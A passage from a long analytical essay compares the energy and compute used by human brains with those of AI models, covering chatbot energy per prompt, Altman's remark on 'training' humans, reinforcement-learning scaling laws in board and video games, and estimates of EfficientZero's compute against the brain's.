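By the age of 20, a brain has used

20 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 3,500,000 Wh

or 3,500 kWh. The whole body uses about five times as much, or 17,500 kWh. This is a rough figure, because children are smaller than adults and active people use more energy than people at rest.

It's hard to find a measured figure to set against this for the newest models. Companies haven't disclosed the energy that went into training several of them, as *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that a leading training run in 2026 takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and assumes that the hardware does 10¹² operations per joule. That gives

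3 × 10²⁶ / 10¹² = 3 × 10¹⁴ joules ≈ 83 million kWh

which is what 24,000 brains, or nearly 5,000 whole bodies, use in 20 years.

The assumed efficiency is optimistic for older chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, but large training runs usually reach less than half of a chip's top speed. On H100s, the same run would probably use 150 million kWh or more.

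Apertus, a family of open language models from Switzerland, has better records. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) estimates that pretraining the first version used roughly 5 million kWh, which is what 1,400 brains use in 20 years. The developers multiplied the measured hours of chip use by an assumed 560 watts per chip. Version 1.5 continued training from the first version. Its main logged training runs used about 1.1 million kWh, but the whole project was allocated enough chip time to use about 5 million, so counting only the main runs can apparently miss most of the energy.

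Counting the energy used to produce a person's food and a model's electricity would raise both totals. Gas-fired power stations use roughly two units of fuel energy for each unit of electricity, and modern food production uses several units of energy for each unit that people eat.

### Answering a question

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed measurement of a commercial chatbot's energy use. Google monitored the machines that run its Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the ordinary processors and memory beside them 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept ready for sudden demand 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead 0.02 Wh. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of the data centres gave 0.10 Wh. These figures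 exclude training, outside networks and the user's device.

Other recent figures are similar. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain what that included. Epoch AI estimated 0.3 Wh. A widely cited estimate from 2023 was about 3 Wh. Only a few companies have published their own numbers, according to *TokWatt* (2026), a database of such figures.

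A brain uses 0.24 Wh in 43 seconds, the same as the median chatbot prompt. If a person spends ten minutes on a question, their brain uses 3.3 Wh. That is 14 times as much as the median prompt, and their whole body uses about 70 times as much as the prompt. If the question takes them two seconds, their brain uses about a twentieth as much as the prompt. Someone also has to read the chatbot's answer, and if that takes 43 seconds, their brain uses as much energy as the data centre used to write it.

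These ratios assume that the two answers are equally good and that one prompt is enough. They also use a median. Elsworth and colleagues rank Google's models by average energy per prompt and report the average for the model that serves the middle prompt, so a small share of very long answers doesn't affect the figure. A program that works on a task for hours can use far more than 0.24 Wh.

### Altman on the energy it takes to raise a person

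On 20 February 2026, at an event in India hosted by The Indian Express, Altman complained that people compare the energy of training a model with the energy a person needs to answer one question. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, according to the newspaper's *‘Humans use lot of energy too’* (2026). He cited 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He considered it fairer to compare a person with an already trained model, and thought AI had probably caught up on that measure.

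Thubron (2026), in *Sam Altman compares AI energy use to the cost of "training" humans*, reports that the remark was not well received. TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* calls the comparison hypocritical because it seems to count a person's whole life but not the model's training. The article also objects that Altman made people sound as if they exist only to complete tasks.

If training counts for both, a leading model uses thousands of times as much energy as one person. If it counts for neither, Google's figure supports Altman for most questions that take a person more than about a minute. TweakTown's first objection is right about any comparison that counts training only for the person. The Indian Express summarised Altman's view that way, although his quoted words are less clear. Evolution doesn't help his case, because the people who designed the chips and wrote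 the training text evolved too. A child would also eat whether or not anyone wanted questions answered, whereas a new data centre adds to the demand for electricity.

### How the boundary changes the ratio

A company can train a model once and copy it for everyone, but each person's brain has to learn separately. If 100 million people use a model that took 83 million kWh to train, each user's share is 0.83 kWh, less than their brain uses in two days. If the model answers a billion prompts a day for a year, training adds 0.23 Wh to the energy used per prompt, about as much as answering it takes. If it answered more prompts per day or stayed in use longer, answering would use more energy in total than training did.

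The 3,500 kWh used during a person's upbringing can also be spread over a career of roughly 40 years, or 80,000 working hours. That comes to 44 Wh per hour, more than twice what the brain uses in an hour of work.

The table shows how far the ratio moves for the same three comparisons when the boundary changes. The ten-minute question uses Google's median prompt.

| Comparison | Counted for the person | Counted for the machine | Machine's energy use |
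|---|---|---|---|
| Atari game | Extra effort only, 2 Wh | Cards and processors, 27 kWh | 14,000 times more |
| Atari game | Brain during practice, 40 Wh | Cards, 8.4 kWh | 210 times more |
| Atari game | Brain for 20 years, 3,500 kWh | Cards, 8.4 kWh | 420 times less |
| Growing up | Brain, 3,500 kWh | Whole training run, 83 million kWh | 24,000 times more |
| Growing up | Body, 17,500 kWh | One user's share, 0.83 kWh | 21,000 times less |
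| Ten-minute question | Extra effort only, 0.17 Wh | Data centre, 0.24 Wh | 1.4 times more |
| Ten-minute question | Body, 17 Wh | AI chips only, 0.10 Wh | 170 times less |

The best row to use depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot for a task needs to count only the energy that the choice adds, which excludes the energy used in the person's upbringing and the model's past training. Someone planning power stations needs the total for all users. *TokWatt* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours (565 billion kWh) in 2026, with 31 per cent going to servers built for AI. Those servers would use 175 terawatt-hours, about an eighth of what the world's eight billion human brains use in a year.

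### Why energy says little about operations

Energy use is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, which depends on the hardware. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations in two hours. Four V100 cards, at up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, could do at most 10¹⁹ in seven hours, and small networks rarely use a card's full capacity. EfficientZero may therefore have used fewer operations than the tester's brain, despite using 210 times as much energy. If the brain instead does 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the ratio of operations changes a hundredfold, but the energy ratio stays the same.

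Some machines can be much more energy-efficient than others. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's latest AI chip is 30 times as energy-efficient as the first one it offered to the public.

Much of the energy a chip uses goes to moving data rather than arithmetic. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules), but fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. Even if the chip used the fetched numbers in 1,000 additions, fetching them would take 64 times as much energy as the additions. The ratio is lower for multiplication, which takes more energy than addition, and for numbers stored in small memories close to the chip's arithmetic units.

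EfficientZero's first layer reuses a few thousand weights across the image, while a later layer uses millions of weights once each. If a chip processed a single screen and had to fetch every weight from memory, the later layer would probably use much more energy than the first, even though it does less arithmetic.

Chatbot companies reduce the energy used per prompt by processing many prompts together, so that each fetched weight serves all of them. Some benchmarks run one prompt at a time, so they probably overstate the energy used in commercial service. Elsworth and colleagues cite two measurements of energy per prompt for the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differ by a factor of six. The two methods also counted different parts of the machine.

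Each synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch its weights. It still has to send spikes, and it saves energy by sending them infrequently. Quanta Magazine reports that a neuron could transmit the most information by firing about 250 times a second, but that it transmits the most per unit of energy when it fires fewer than ten times a second.

How close the brain's energy efficiency comes to the physical limits is disputed. Levy and Calvert calculate that a neuron's computation falls short of the ideal number of bits per joule by a factor of 10⁸. *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, argues that the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of the limit for sending signals. Both may be true, because the essay takes the layout of the wiring as given and considers only the energy used for signalling.

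Even very efficient hardware can waste energy on a task that doesn't suit it. A person who multiplies two four-digit numbers in a minute uses about 1,200 joules of brain energy. A chip uses about a trillion times less, on the order of a nanojoule, mostly to fetch the numbers. The chip does the multiplication in a single operation, so the brain's 1,200 joules are a poor guide to how much computation the task requires.

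## How the required network grows as games get harder

EfficientZero plays Pong with about three million parameters. To estimate from this how large a network a harder task needs, we would also have to know how much the network or its training must grow when the task becomes harder by a known amount. Few researchers have measured this directly. Most scaling studies instead keep the game fixed and measure how much better a program plays as its network grows.

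### Hex on boards of seven sizes

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same at every board size, so a researcher can make the game harder just by enlarging the board. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used AlphaZero, a method that combines self-play with tree search, to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each.

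Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of these networks during training. Each played 1,024 games against every other snapshot for the same board, and he used the results to calculate Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two players have ratings r₁ and r₂, the first player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

He set perfect play at zero, using a program called MoHex that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. For each board, he then found the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of training compute, C. Between random and perfect play, these ratings follow

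Elo = 510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · b − 4,400

where b is the width of the board. Doubling the compute adds about 150 points, enough to win roughly 70 per cent of games, which Jones rounds to two thirds. He notes that the same thing happens in a much simpler game, where each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the opponent wins two thirds of the time. Hex might therefore come down to choosing from a pool of strategies that grows with compute, though Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

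For perfect play, the rating is zero, so

log₁₀ C = (430 · b + 4,400) / 510

Each extra row and column multiplies the compute by about 7, because it adds 430/510 = 0.84 to the base-10 logarithm. A 9 by 9 board needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, and Jones's fastest program took just under three hours on one graphics card.

People often play Hex on larger boards. For a 19 by 19 board, the formula gives

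log₁₀ C = (430 · 19 + 4,400) / 510 ≈ 24.65

or about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The board has only four and a half times as many cells as the 9 by 9 board but needs about 270 million times as much compute. The total is over four times the central estimate for everything a human brain computes by the age of 30.

This extrapolation is very uncertain. When Jones instead rated the snapshots by their games against a single top program, the three constants changed to 600, 590 and 4,700. On a 9 by 9 board, the two sets of constants give estimates that differ by a factor of three. On a 19 by 19 board, the alternative set gives 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations, 75 times as many as the original. Jones found that results from small boards predicted those from larger ones well, but he could test this only up to 9 by 9.

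The slope also depends on how well the program has to play. Jones reports that the compute needed to do any better than random play grows by a factor of 4 per step in board size, instead of 7, though his published constants imply only about 2. Nobody plays perfectly on a 19 by 19 board, so matching a good human player would take much less than 10²⁴ operations. Programs overtook people on large boards in 2020, almost certainly with far less compute than that.

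These slopes are for training compute rather than network size. Jones found that a network with about 500,000 parameters could play perfectly on a 9 by 9 board, but he didn't look for the smallest network that could do so on each board. He used early trials to set a maximum of 2 neurons per layer for the smallest board, 16 for the 5 by 5 board and 1,024 for the largest. The required network probably also grows quickly with board size, but these limits are a poor measure of how quickly.

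A program can also make up for less training by searching more during play. When Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move on the 9 by 9 board, he found that ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search. If a network has to examine 60 positions per move to reach a certain level, one trained with ten times the compute needs only about 4. The training a game requires for a given standard of play therefore depends on how much the program searches.

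### Connect Four and Pentago

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) applied AlphaZero to two other board games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a vertical grid and try to get four in a row. In Pentago, they need five in a row, and each player ends their turn by rotating a quarter of the board. The researchers trained networks with between 4 and 256 neurons per layer, repeating the training six times for each version.

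They measured playing strength, γ, so that a player of strength γ₁ has an expected score of γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂) against one of strength γ₂. In both games,

γ ∝ N^0.88 when networks of N parameters train for as long as they keep improving

γ ∝ C^0.55 when the network is the best size for the training compute C

(The first exponent is 0.87 for Pentago.) Doubling the parameters multiplies the strength by 1.84, which gives an expected score of 65 per cent against the smaller network. Doubling the compute gives an expected score of 59 per cent. The best network size grows with compute C as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times as large and trains on about 2.4 times as many positions.

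In Hex, strength grows much faster with compute (the exponent is about 1.3), and it isn't clear why. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that laws like these let a developer choose the network size and compute budget before training. They are less useful for estimating what a different game needs. Connect Four and Pentago have almost the same exponent, even though Connect Four has at most 7 legal moves per turn and Pentago has up to 288.

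Oware, a game in which players move seeds between pits, has at most 6 legal moves on each turn, but its games are much longer. Its exponents were lower (0.75 for parameters and 0.37 for compute), but they are unreliable because training was too short. The largest networks also played worse than smaller ones, although a large network can represent any strategy that a small one can. Neumann and Gros suspect that their encoding of the board made training unstable.

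Neumann and Gros's formula suggests that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks up to 100 times too small for the compute spent on training them. Both programs improved very little late in training, as expected if the networks were too small. But DeepMind's networks were convolutional and played much bigger games, and nobody has trained the larger versions to check. A smaller network can also work better during play, because it lets the program examine more positions in the same time. When Neumann and Gros fixed the computation per move in Connect Four, increasing the network's size beyond a certain point stopped improving play.

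In both games, larger networks also learned more from the same number of positions. This supports the idea that a bigger brain should need less experience, but it doesn't show how much less.

### Measuring progress in single-player games

A single-player game has no opponent to rate a program against, and equal gains in score can take different amounts of skill. In StarPilot, a spaceship shooter, getting from an average of 0 to 10 points takes skill in aiming and dodging, but getting from 15 to 20 takes little more. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) therefore uses a measure called intrinsic performance, I, which is the least compute with which any network in a family of different sizes reaches a given score. If averaging 15 points takes at least 10¹⁶ operations, every program that averages 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁶, however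 much compute it used.

They tested StarPilot and two other games with randomly generated levels, CoinRun and FruitBot, each in an easy and a hard mode. They also used a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 and a simple task of naming handwritten digits. After an initial period of training, the results fitted

I^−β = (N₀/N)^α + (E₀/E)^ε

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of environment steps, and the other symbols are fitted constants. As in the language-model scaling law, one term shrinks with more parameters and the other with more data.

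The best network size grew with training compute, C, as C^0.40 to C^0.65 in the games with generated levels, C^0.76 in Dota 2, and C^0.66 to C^0.80 in the digit task. These exponents are similar to those for language models, but the best networks for games are much smaller at the same compute. For about 9 × 10¹⁷ training operations, the formulas give about 800,000 parameters for Dota 2 and 85 million for language.

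Hilton and colleagues think the main reason is that rewards in games come long after the actions that earned them. They tested this with the digit task, where a reward really depends only on the latest answer. They made the program also credit each reward to earlier answers, over a horizon of h steps, so that rewards for other digits acted as noise. The number of steps needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy then closely followed

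a + b · h

where a and b depend on the network and the accuracy required. With a long enough horizon, doubling it nearly doubles the data a network needs. The horizon changed how much training a network of a given size required, but had little clear effect on the exponent. A network needs about 2,000 times as much training to use compute efficiently on Dota 2 as on the digit task with a horizon of one. The test leaves out exploration, though, because every digit is independent of what the program did before.

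By the same calculation as for language models, going from the best network size for a given budget to unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 3 to 6 in the games with generated levels and about 12 in Dota 2, compared with about 7 for language. Size alone therefore can't explain how quickly people learn these games. Hilton and colleagues estimate that an infinitely wide network would need 18 million steps to reach the skill in StarPilot that a person reaches after a few slowed-down games, which is about 10,000 times as much play. For Dota 2, they estimate 100 to 1,000 times as much. They consider the StarPilot comparison unfair because people can already recognize objects, and the Dota 2 one somewhat fairer because the program receives a structured description of the game instead of pixels.

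### Extrapolating to a brain-sized network

Forecasters who base a network's size on the brain need a scaling law to estimate the compute for training it. Hilton and colleagues warn that this means extrapolating very far, and that their exponents aren't precise enough for confident conclusions. Applying their formulas to a network with 10¹⁴ parameters, one for each synapse in the usual low estimate for the brain, shows how serious the problem is.

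| Task | Exponent | Largest network in the fitted range | Operations to train 10¹⁴ parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, horizon of 1 | 0.80 | 16 million | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Dota 2 | 0.76 | 2.1 million | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| StarPilot, easy | 0.65 | 5 million | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| StarPilot, hard | 0.54 | 1.2 million | 3 × 10³² |
| CoinRun, hard | 0.43 | 590,000 | 3 × 10³⁶ |
| FruitBot, easy | 0.40 | 170,000 | 10³⁹ |

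The results differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁴ because small differences in the exponent have a large effect when the network grows by a factor of millions. Hilton and colleagues suggest that careful measurement might give an exponent of about 0.5 for every task, as for language. Even then, some tasks would need far more training than others for a network of the same size.

Operations per decision may also be a better measure of network size than parameter count. When Hilton and colleagues used it, their results for wider networks agreed much better with those for deeper ones. The choice of measure matters for comparisons with the brain, which can't share weights as convolutional networks do.

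These formulas give the best network size for a given amount of compute. None of them shows that any task needs 10¹⁴ parameters, and the brain's size has to come from outside the formulas.

### When larger networks played worse

For years, many reinforcement-learning programs did worse when researchers enlarged their networks. An image classifier trains on fixed answers, but DQN and its successors train on their own estimates and on data from their own play, both of which change during training. BBF needed periodic resets, among other measures, to benefit from its larger network.

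In *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024) tested larger networks on 20 Atari games, with far more play than Atari 100k allows. When they made the second-last layer of Rainbow's network eight times as wide, its score fell by about 40 per cent. They then replaced that layer with a mixture of experts, which is a set of smaller networks. Each expert receives its own weighted blend of information from different parts of the screen, and the program combines their outputs. Going from one expert to eight raised the score by 20 per cent.

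The improvement came mostly from the structure, though. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues shrank the experts until the whole layer had about as many parameters as the original, Rainbow played just as well. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports another improvement that doesn't depend on size. The network predicts future reward by assigning probabilities to a range of values instead of giving a single number. This raised scores by a similar proportion with one, two, four or eight experts.

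The world-model program DreamerV3 gains more clearly from size. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* describes changes that keep its training stable enough to use the same settings for very different tasks. The paper also compares six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on a survival game called Crafter and a task in a 3D world. Larger versions scored higher and needed less play to reach a given score. But in a comparison in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* (2025), a larger DreamerV3 was better at making a simulated two-legged walker run and worse at making a four-legged robot walk.

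The largest gains from size have come from depth. Most reinforcement-learning networks have two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) used up to 1,024 on simulated tasks such as moving a body through a maze or handling objects. The program received no rewards or demonstrations. It learned to reach the goals it was given through contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell states that followed an action from states that didn't. Greater depth improved performance 2- to 50-fold, and the deeper networks learned new kinds of behaviour.

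Later work suggests that some of those layers made up for a poor design. *ANCRe* (2026) changed how the layers connect, and a 16-layer network matched or beat an ordinary one with 64 layers. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), the program learned from sequences of three actions instead of single ones. On a hard maze, two layers did about as well as 16 had, although extra depth still helped on another task. The maze and robot were the same as before, so the required network size depends on the learning method as well as the task.

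Not all methods benefit from deeper networks. Among methods for reaching commanded goals, *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites contrastive learning as the main one whose results improve consistently with depth. In *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026), widening layers from 128 to 1,024 units generally improved robot control, but the gains shrank beyond a certain size.

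### How well the laws predict larger runs

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues tested whether small experiments can predict the results of much larger ones. They used StarPilot and Craftax, a survival game with a series of dungeon levels. Both are single-player games, so the researchers had programs play the same levels and counted the higher score as a win. They used these wins to give each program an Elo rating.

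They fitted their laws to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations. At 10¹⁸, the predicted best network size was 31 per cent too high for StarPilot and 3 per cent too high for Craftax, but neither error affected performance much. At 10¹⁹, the programs fell about 80 Elo points short of the prediction in both games. The Craftax program still set a record of 54.0 per cent, up from 20.6 per cent, but it used 135 billion frames of play, compared with 4 billion for the previous record holder.

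The laws also failed to predict a reversal in Craftax. A larger network beat a smaller one with 10¹⁴ operations, did worse with 3 × 10¹⁴, and was ahead again with 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the program first learned to fight enemies and then learned to enter the dungeon, which it could do from the first level without fighting. In their explanation, the program stopped fighting, which freed part of the network for the new skill, and the smaller network could also play more of the game with the same compute. The program's success rates at the two skills fit this explanation. The researchers doubt that one scaling law can apply to every environment.

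Korkmaz (2026) found in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* that the methods that do best with plenty of data aren't necessarily the best with little. A slope measured over billions of steps may therefore not apply to a program that learns from two hours of play.

### Games without a common scale of difficulty

Jones could measure how compute grows with difficulty because Hex has a natural scale for it, the width of the board. Nobody knows how large a Hex board would have to be to match the difficulty of Dota 2, let alone that of running a business or proving a new theorem. The number of legal moves doesn't work as a common scale, since Pentago has far more than Connect Four but almost the same exponents. People's judgments of difficulty don't work either. Hilton and colleagues found that hard modes had no consistent effect on the exponents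 in the games they tested. They suggest that people call a game easy when a nearly perfect score comes quickly, even if the last few points take much more training.

Hex also has fixed rules and a known best result, so researchers can tell exactly when a program has finished learning. Performance improved smoothly on every board, though Jones had wondered whether it would jump suddenly when a program discovered a key idea. He warns that the smoothness may be specific to Hex because its rules are so simple. Open-ended work can require someone to decide what the problem is, and may have no perfect solution to measure progress against.

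Cheap simulation affects the results as well. Jones's program could play about 32,000 games of Hex at once on a single graphics card, whereas a laboratory experiment or a business decision may take weeks to produce a result. Hilton and colleagues include this cost by writing the total as

(N + N₀) · E

where N₀ is now the number of parameters in a network that costs as much to run as one step of the environment. If N₀ is 100,000, replacing a network of 1,000 parameters with one of 10,000 raises the cost per step by only 9 per cent. It is therefore usually wasteful to train a network that is much cheaper to run than its environment.

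An animal can't speed up its environment or live thousands of lives at once, so a larger brain may be worthwhile if it learns more from the same experience. The human brain's size could then partly reflect how scarce experience is, and a machine with a fast simulator might manage with a smaller network and more practice. That option isn't available for tasks that nobody can simulate efficiently.

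## From small game networks to the compute for general intelligence

Nobody can place general intelligence on the same scale of difficulty as Hex or StarPilot, so scaling laws for games can't show how much compute it needs. Some people reason more directly, from the small Atari networks to the brain:

1. Networks with a few million parameters match the human tester's average score on Atari games.
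2. They do this with about as much play as the tester had.
3. The brain's far greater size therefore isn't necessary for learning efficiently.
4. General intelligence may therefore need far less compute than the brain uses.

The argument goes back to November 2021, when readers of the forum LessWrong discussed the paper on EfficientZero. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, pointed out that the program, using about a day of graphics-card time and no experience of other games, had learned as efficiently as people. He wondered what the brain does with the extra five to ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute that some people think human-level intelligence requires. Another participant concluded that researchers now seemed to need fewer new ideas, because poor sample efficiency had been one of the strongest reasons to doubt that deep learning could lead to general intelligence.

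Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the paper in the same month. Yudkowsky thought the result counted against Christiano's view that AI progresses fairly smoothly. Gwern had guessed that MuZero would need about four times as much play to match EfficientZero. Christiano suspected the true factor was higher, but didn't find it extraordinary, since he put the improvements of the previous two years at roughly fourfold and twofold.

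### Whether the game results support the premises

The premise about scores holds only on average. EfficientZero beats the tester on 14 of the 26 games but fails badly on others. A good score can also come from a shortcut, such as following the opponent's paddle. EfficientZero trains a new network for every game, while the tester used one brain for all of them, but this makes little difference to the size comparison because 26 networks of three million parameters have only 78 million in total.

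A more serious problem is that the brain isn't built for Atari. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes a 2018 remark by Christiano that playing chess much better than a person takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". AlphaZero's chess network probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. A small chess program shows only that chess needs very little of what a brain can do, not that the rest of the brain is wasted. Christiano was more hopeful, and thought it conceivable that an intelligence no greater than a crow's could outdo people at science if it were designed for science.

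The premise about play is right if only real steps count. But EfficientZero also practises on billions of imagined steps, and people probably reach the tester's level on many games within 15 minutes. Christiano also argued that reaching this level in two hours mostly means learning to perceive the screen, which he called "totally unrelated to the way in which humans learn such games quickly". An adult can already see, so equal scores after equal play don't show whether the person or the network has the better way of learning.

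### The compute for learning one game

The step from those two premises to the brain's size assumes that a small network uses little compute. EfficientZero didn't.

Ye and colleagues trained it for seven hours on four graphics cards, but how many operations the cards could do depends on the model. Suppose they were RTX 3090s, as one participant in the 2021 discussion guessed. This gaming card from 2020 can do about 3.6 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the limit is

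4 × 3.6 × 10¹³ × 25,200 seconds ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is about a third of the limit for four V100s and, by Carlsmith's central estimate, half the computation a brain does in two hours.

Counting the operations themselves gives a better figure than the cards' top speed, and the settings that Ye and colleagues list allow a rough count. Training draws about 31 million recorded steps. For each draw, the program re-analyses six positions, and searches each of them twice, once to improve the policy and once to improve the value. With 50 simulations per search, that makes

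31 million × 6 × 2 × 50 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ imagined steps

Each imagined step takes about 9 million multiplications and as many additions, so all the imagined steps together take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Turning screens into hidden states for the searches adds roughly 10¹⁷, and updating the weights adds roughly another 10¹⁷. The total is about 5 × 10¹⁷, or 14 per cent of what four RTX 3090s could do in the same time, which is a plausible share for a small network.

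The table compares this total with what a brain does in two hours. The 10¹⁴ row uses Byrnes's estimate, and the other rows use the middle and ends of Carlsmith's range.

| Brain's FLOP/s | Brain's FLOP in two hours | EfficientZero's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 7 times more |
| 10¹⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 times less |
| 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 14 times less |
| 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10²⁰ | 1,400 times less |

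EfficientZero is about 30 million times smaller than the brain if each synapse counts as one parameter, but on the central estimate it used only 14 times less compute than the brain does in two hours. If the tester needed only 15 minutes of practice, the brain's total falls to 9 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than twice EfficientZero's. A small network can use this much compute because it reuses every parameter many times. EfficientZero did nearly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per parameter, whereas a brain does about 70,000 per synapse in two hours.

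These ratios leave out the tester's earlier life, which would add roughly 10²⁴ operations to the brain's side. They also count brain activity unrelated to the game, such as sitting upright and listening for other sounds. Open Philanthropy warns that Carlsmith's estimates "should be held lightly". Even so, the Atari results don't support Gwern's five to ten orders of magnitude. They show that a learner can make up for having far fewer connections by performing far more operations per connection, at least on tasks as simple as an Atari game.

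### From an Atari game to the world

The processor in a 1977 Atari console runs at about a million cycles per second. A modern graphics card can do about 10¹⁴ operations per second and draw scenes that look almost real. The commenter who likened EfficientZero to an insect-sized brain used the ratio between these speeds, about 10⁸, to estimate how much larger its world model would have to be to predict the real world instead of an Atari game. Three million parameters times 10⁸ is 3 × 10¹⁴, about the number of synapses in the human brain.

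That match is probably a coincidence. Rendering realistic graphics requires computing the colour of every pixel, while EfficientZero's world model leaves out any detail that doesn't affect its predictions. Similarly, a person planning a trip to the shops doesn't picture every leaf along the way. But rendering doesn't include working out how the people in the scene will behave, which is often the hardest thing to predict. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more in either direction, but it does show why we can't infer much from success in a simple world about the size of network that a complicated one requires.

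Search also becomes harder as the number of possible actions grows. Pong has six moves, so there are about 60 million ways to play the next ten steps, and EfficientZero examines 50 continuations. A language model chooses each token from a list of roughly 100,000, so there are about 10⁵⁰ ways to write the next ten tokens. The network's initial predictions have to rule out nearly all of them before search can help.

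People avoid much of this computation by planning at several levels. In a discussion of EfficientZero, Byrnes gave the example of deciding to buy cucumbers, a single thought that covers millions of muscle movements. EfficientZero plans one step at a time, which he considered a kind of brute force that probably wouldn't scale to common sense. If a program could plan in larger units, the computation it needs might grow much more slowly as the world became more complicated, but we can't tell how much more slowly from EfficientZero's results.

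Another participant argued that long tasks might need surprisingly few examples. EfficientZero's two hours of Atari amount to about 1,000 seven-second clips. If a demanding job also took 1,000 examples, of 20,000 hours each, a program would need 20 million hours of experience, or ten million times as much as EfficientZero. The participant expected that ten billion dollars' worth of hardware running for 100 days in 2030 would provide ten billion times EfficientZero's compute, enough to train a network 1,000 times larger on that much experience.

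Byrnes replied that the right examples don't exist for many jobs. A collection of research essays contains the finished ideas but not the thinking that led to them, so a network could learn the ideas without learning how to come up with new ones. The number 1,000 is also doubtful. Even within Atari, matching people on all 57 games took MEME about 900 times as much play as EfficientZero had. Most jobs involve more hidden causes and rarer successes than any of those games.

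### Ranking brains and networks by lifetime compute

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the efficiency of the brain, compares learners by training compute instead of size. In 2022 he proposed that the capabilities of the best brains and networks are roughly proportional to

P = C · T

where C is the number of operations per unit of time and T is how long the learner trains. For a brain, T is a lifetime. He assumes that the learner also has enough storage for the data it meets. The table shows some of his estimates.

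| Brain or network | Operations in training or a lifetime |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| DQN | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

The honey bee is the animal closest to DQN on this list, and Cannell suspects that most people would also rank DQN's intelligence near a bee's or perhaps a lizard's. Calculating from DQN's usual settings gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which puts it even closer to the bee. EfficientZero's 5 × 10¹⁷ would put it slightly above the bee, level with AlexNet.

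On this view, a tiny network can learn Pong with about as much compute as an insect uses in its lifetime because Pong is a single, simple task. A person uses roughly ten million times as much compute and learns to do almost anything. Cannell would answer Gwern's question by saying that generality requires the extra compute, because a general system needs many specialised parts and each of them has to learn.

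The ranking fits the broad pattern well, but the pattern is a loose test. Nobody can say whether a Go program is more intelligent than a lizard, so the order depends partly on which systems Cannell chose and how he judged them. He also lists the computation that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum at 5 × 10²⁸ operations, thousands of times the human total, though it produced no intelligence. He therefore treats compute as something that limits capability but doesn't guarantee it.

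The formula also leaves out differences between algorithms. With the same amount of play and the same settings, EfficientZero's median score was almost five times MuZero's. Cannell accepts that general intelligence may need new algorithms, but he thinks good ideas are cheap compared with the hardware for testing them. He expected AI to become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, and put the chance of general intelligence by 2032 at 75 per cent.

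### One gaming computer

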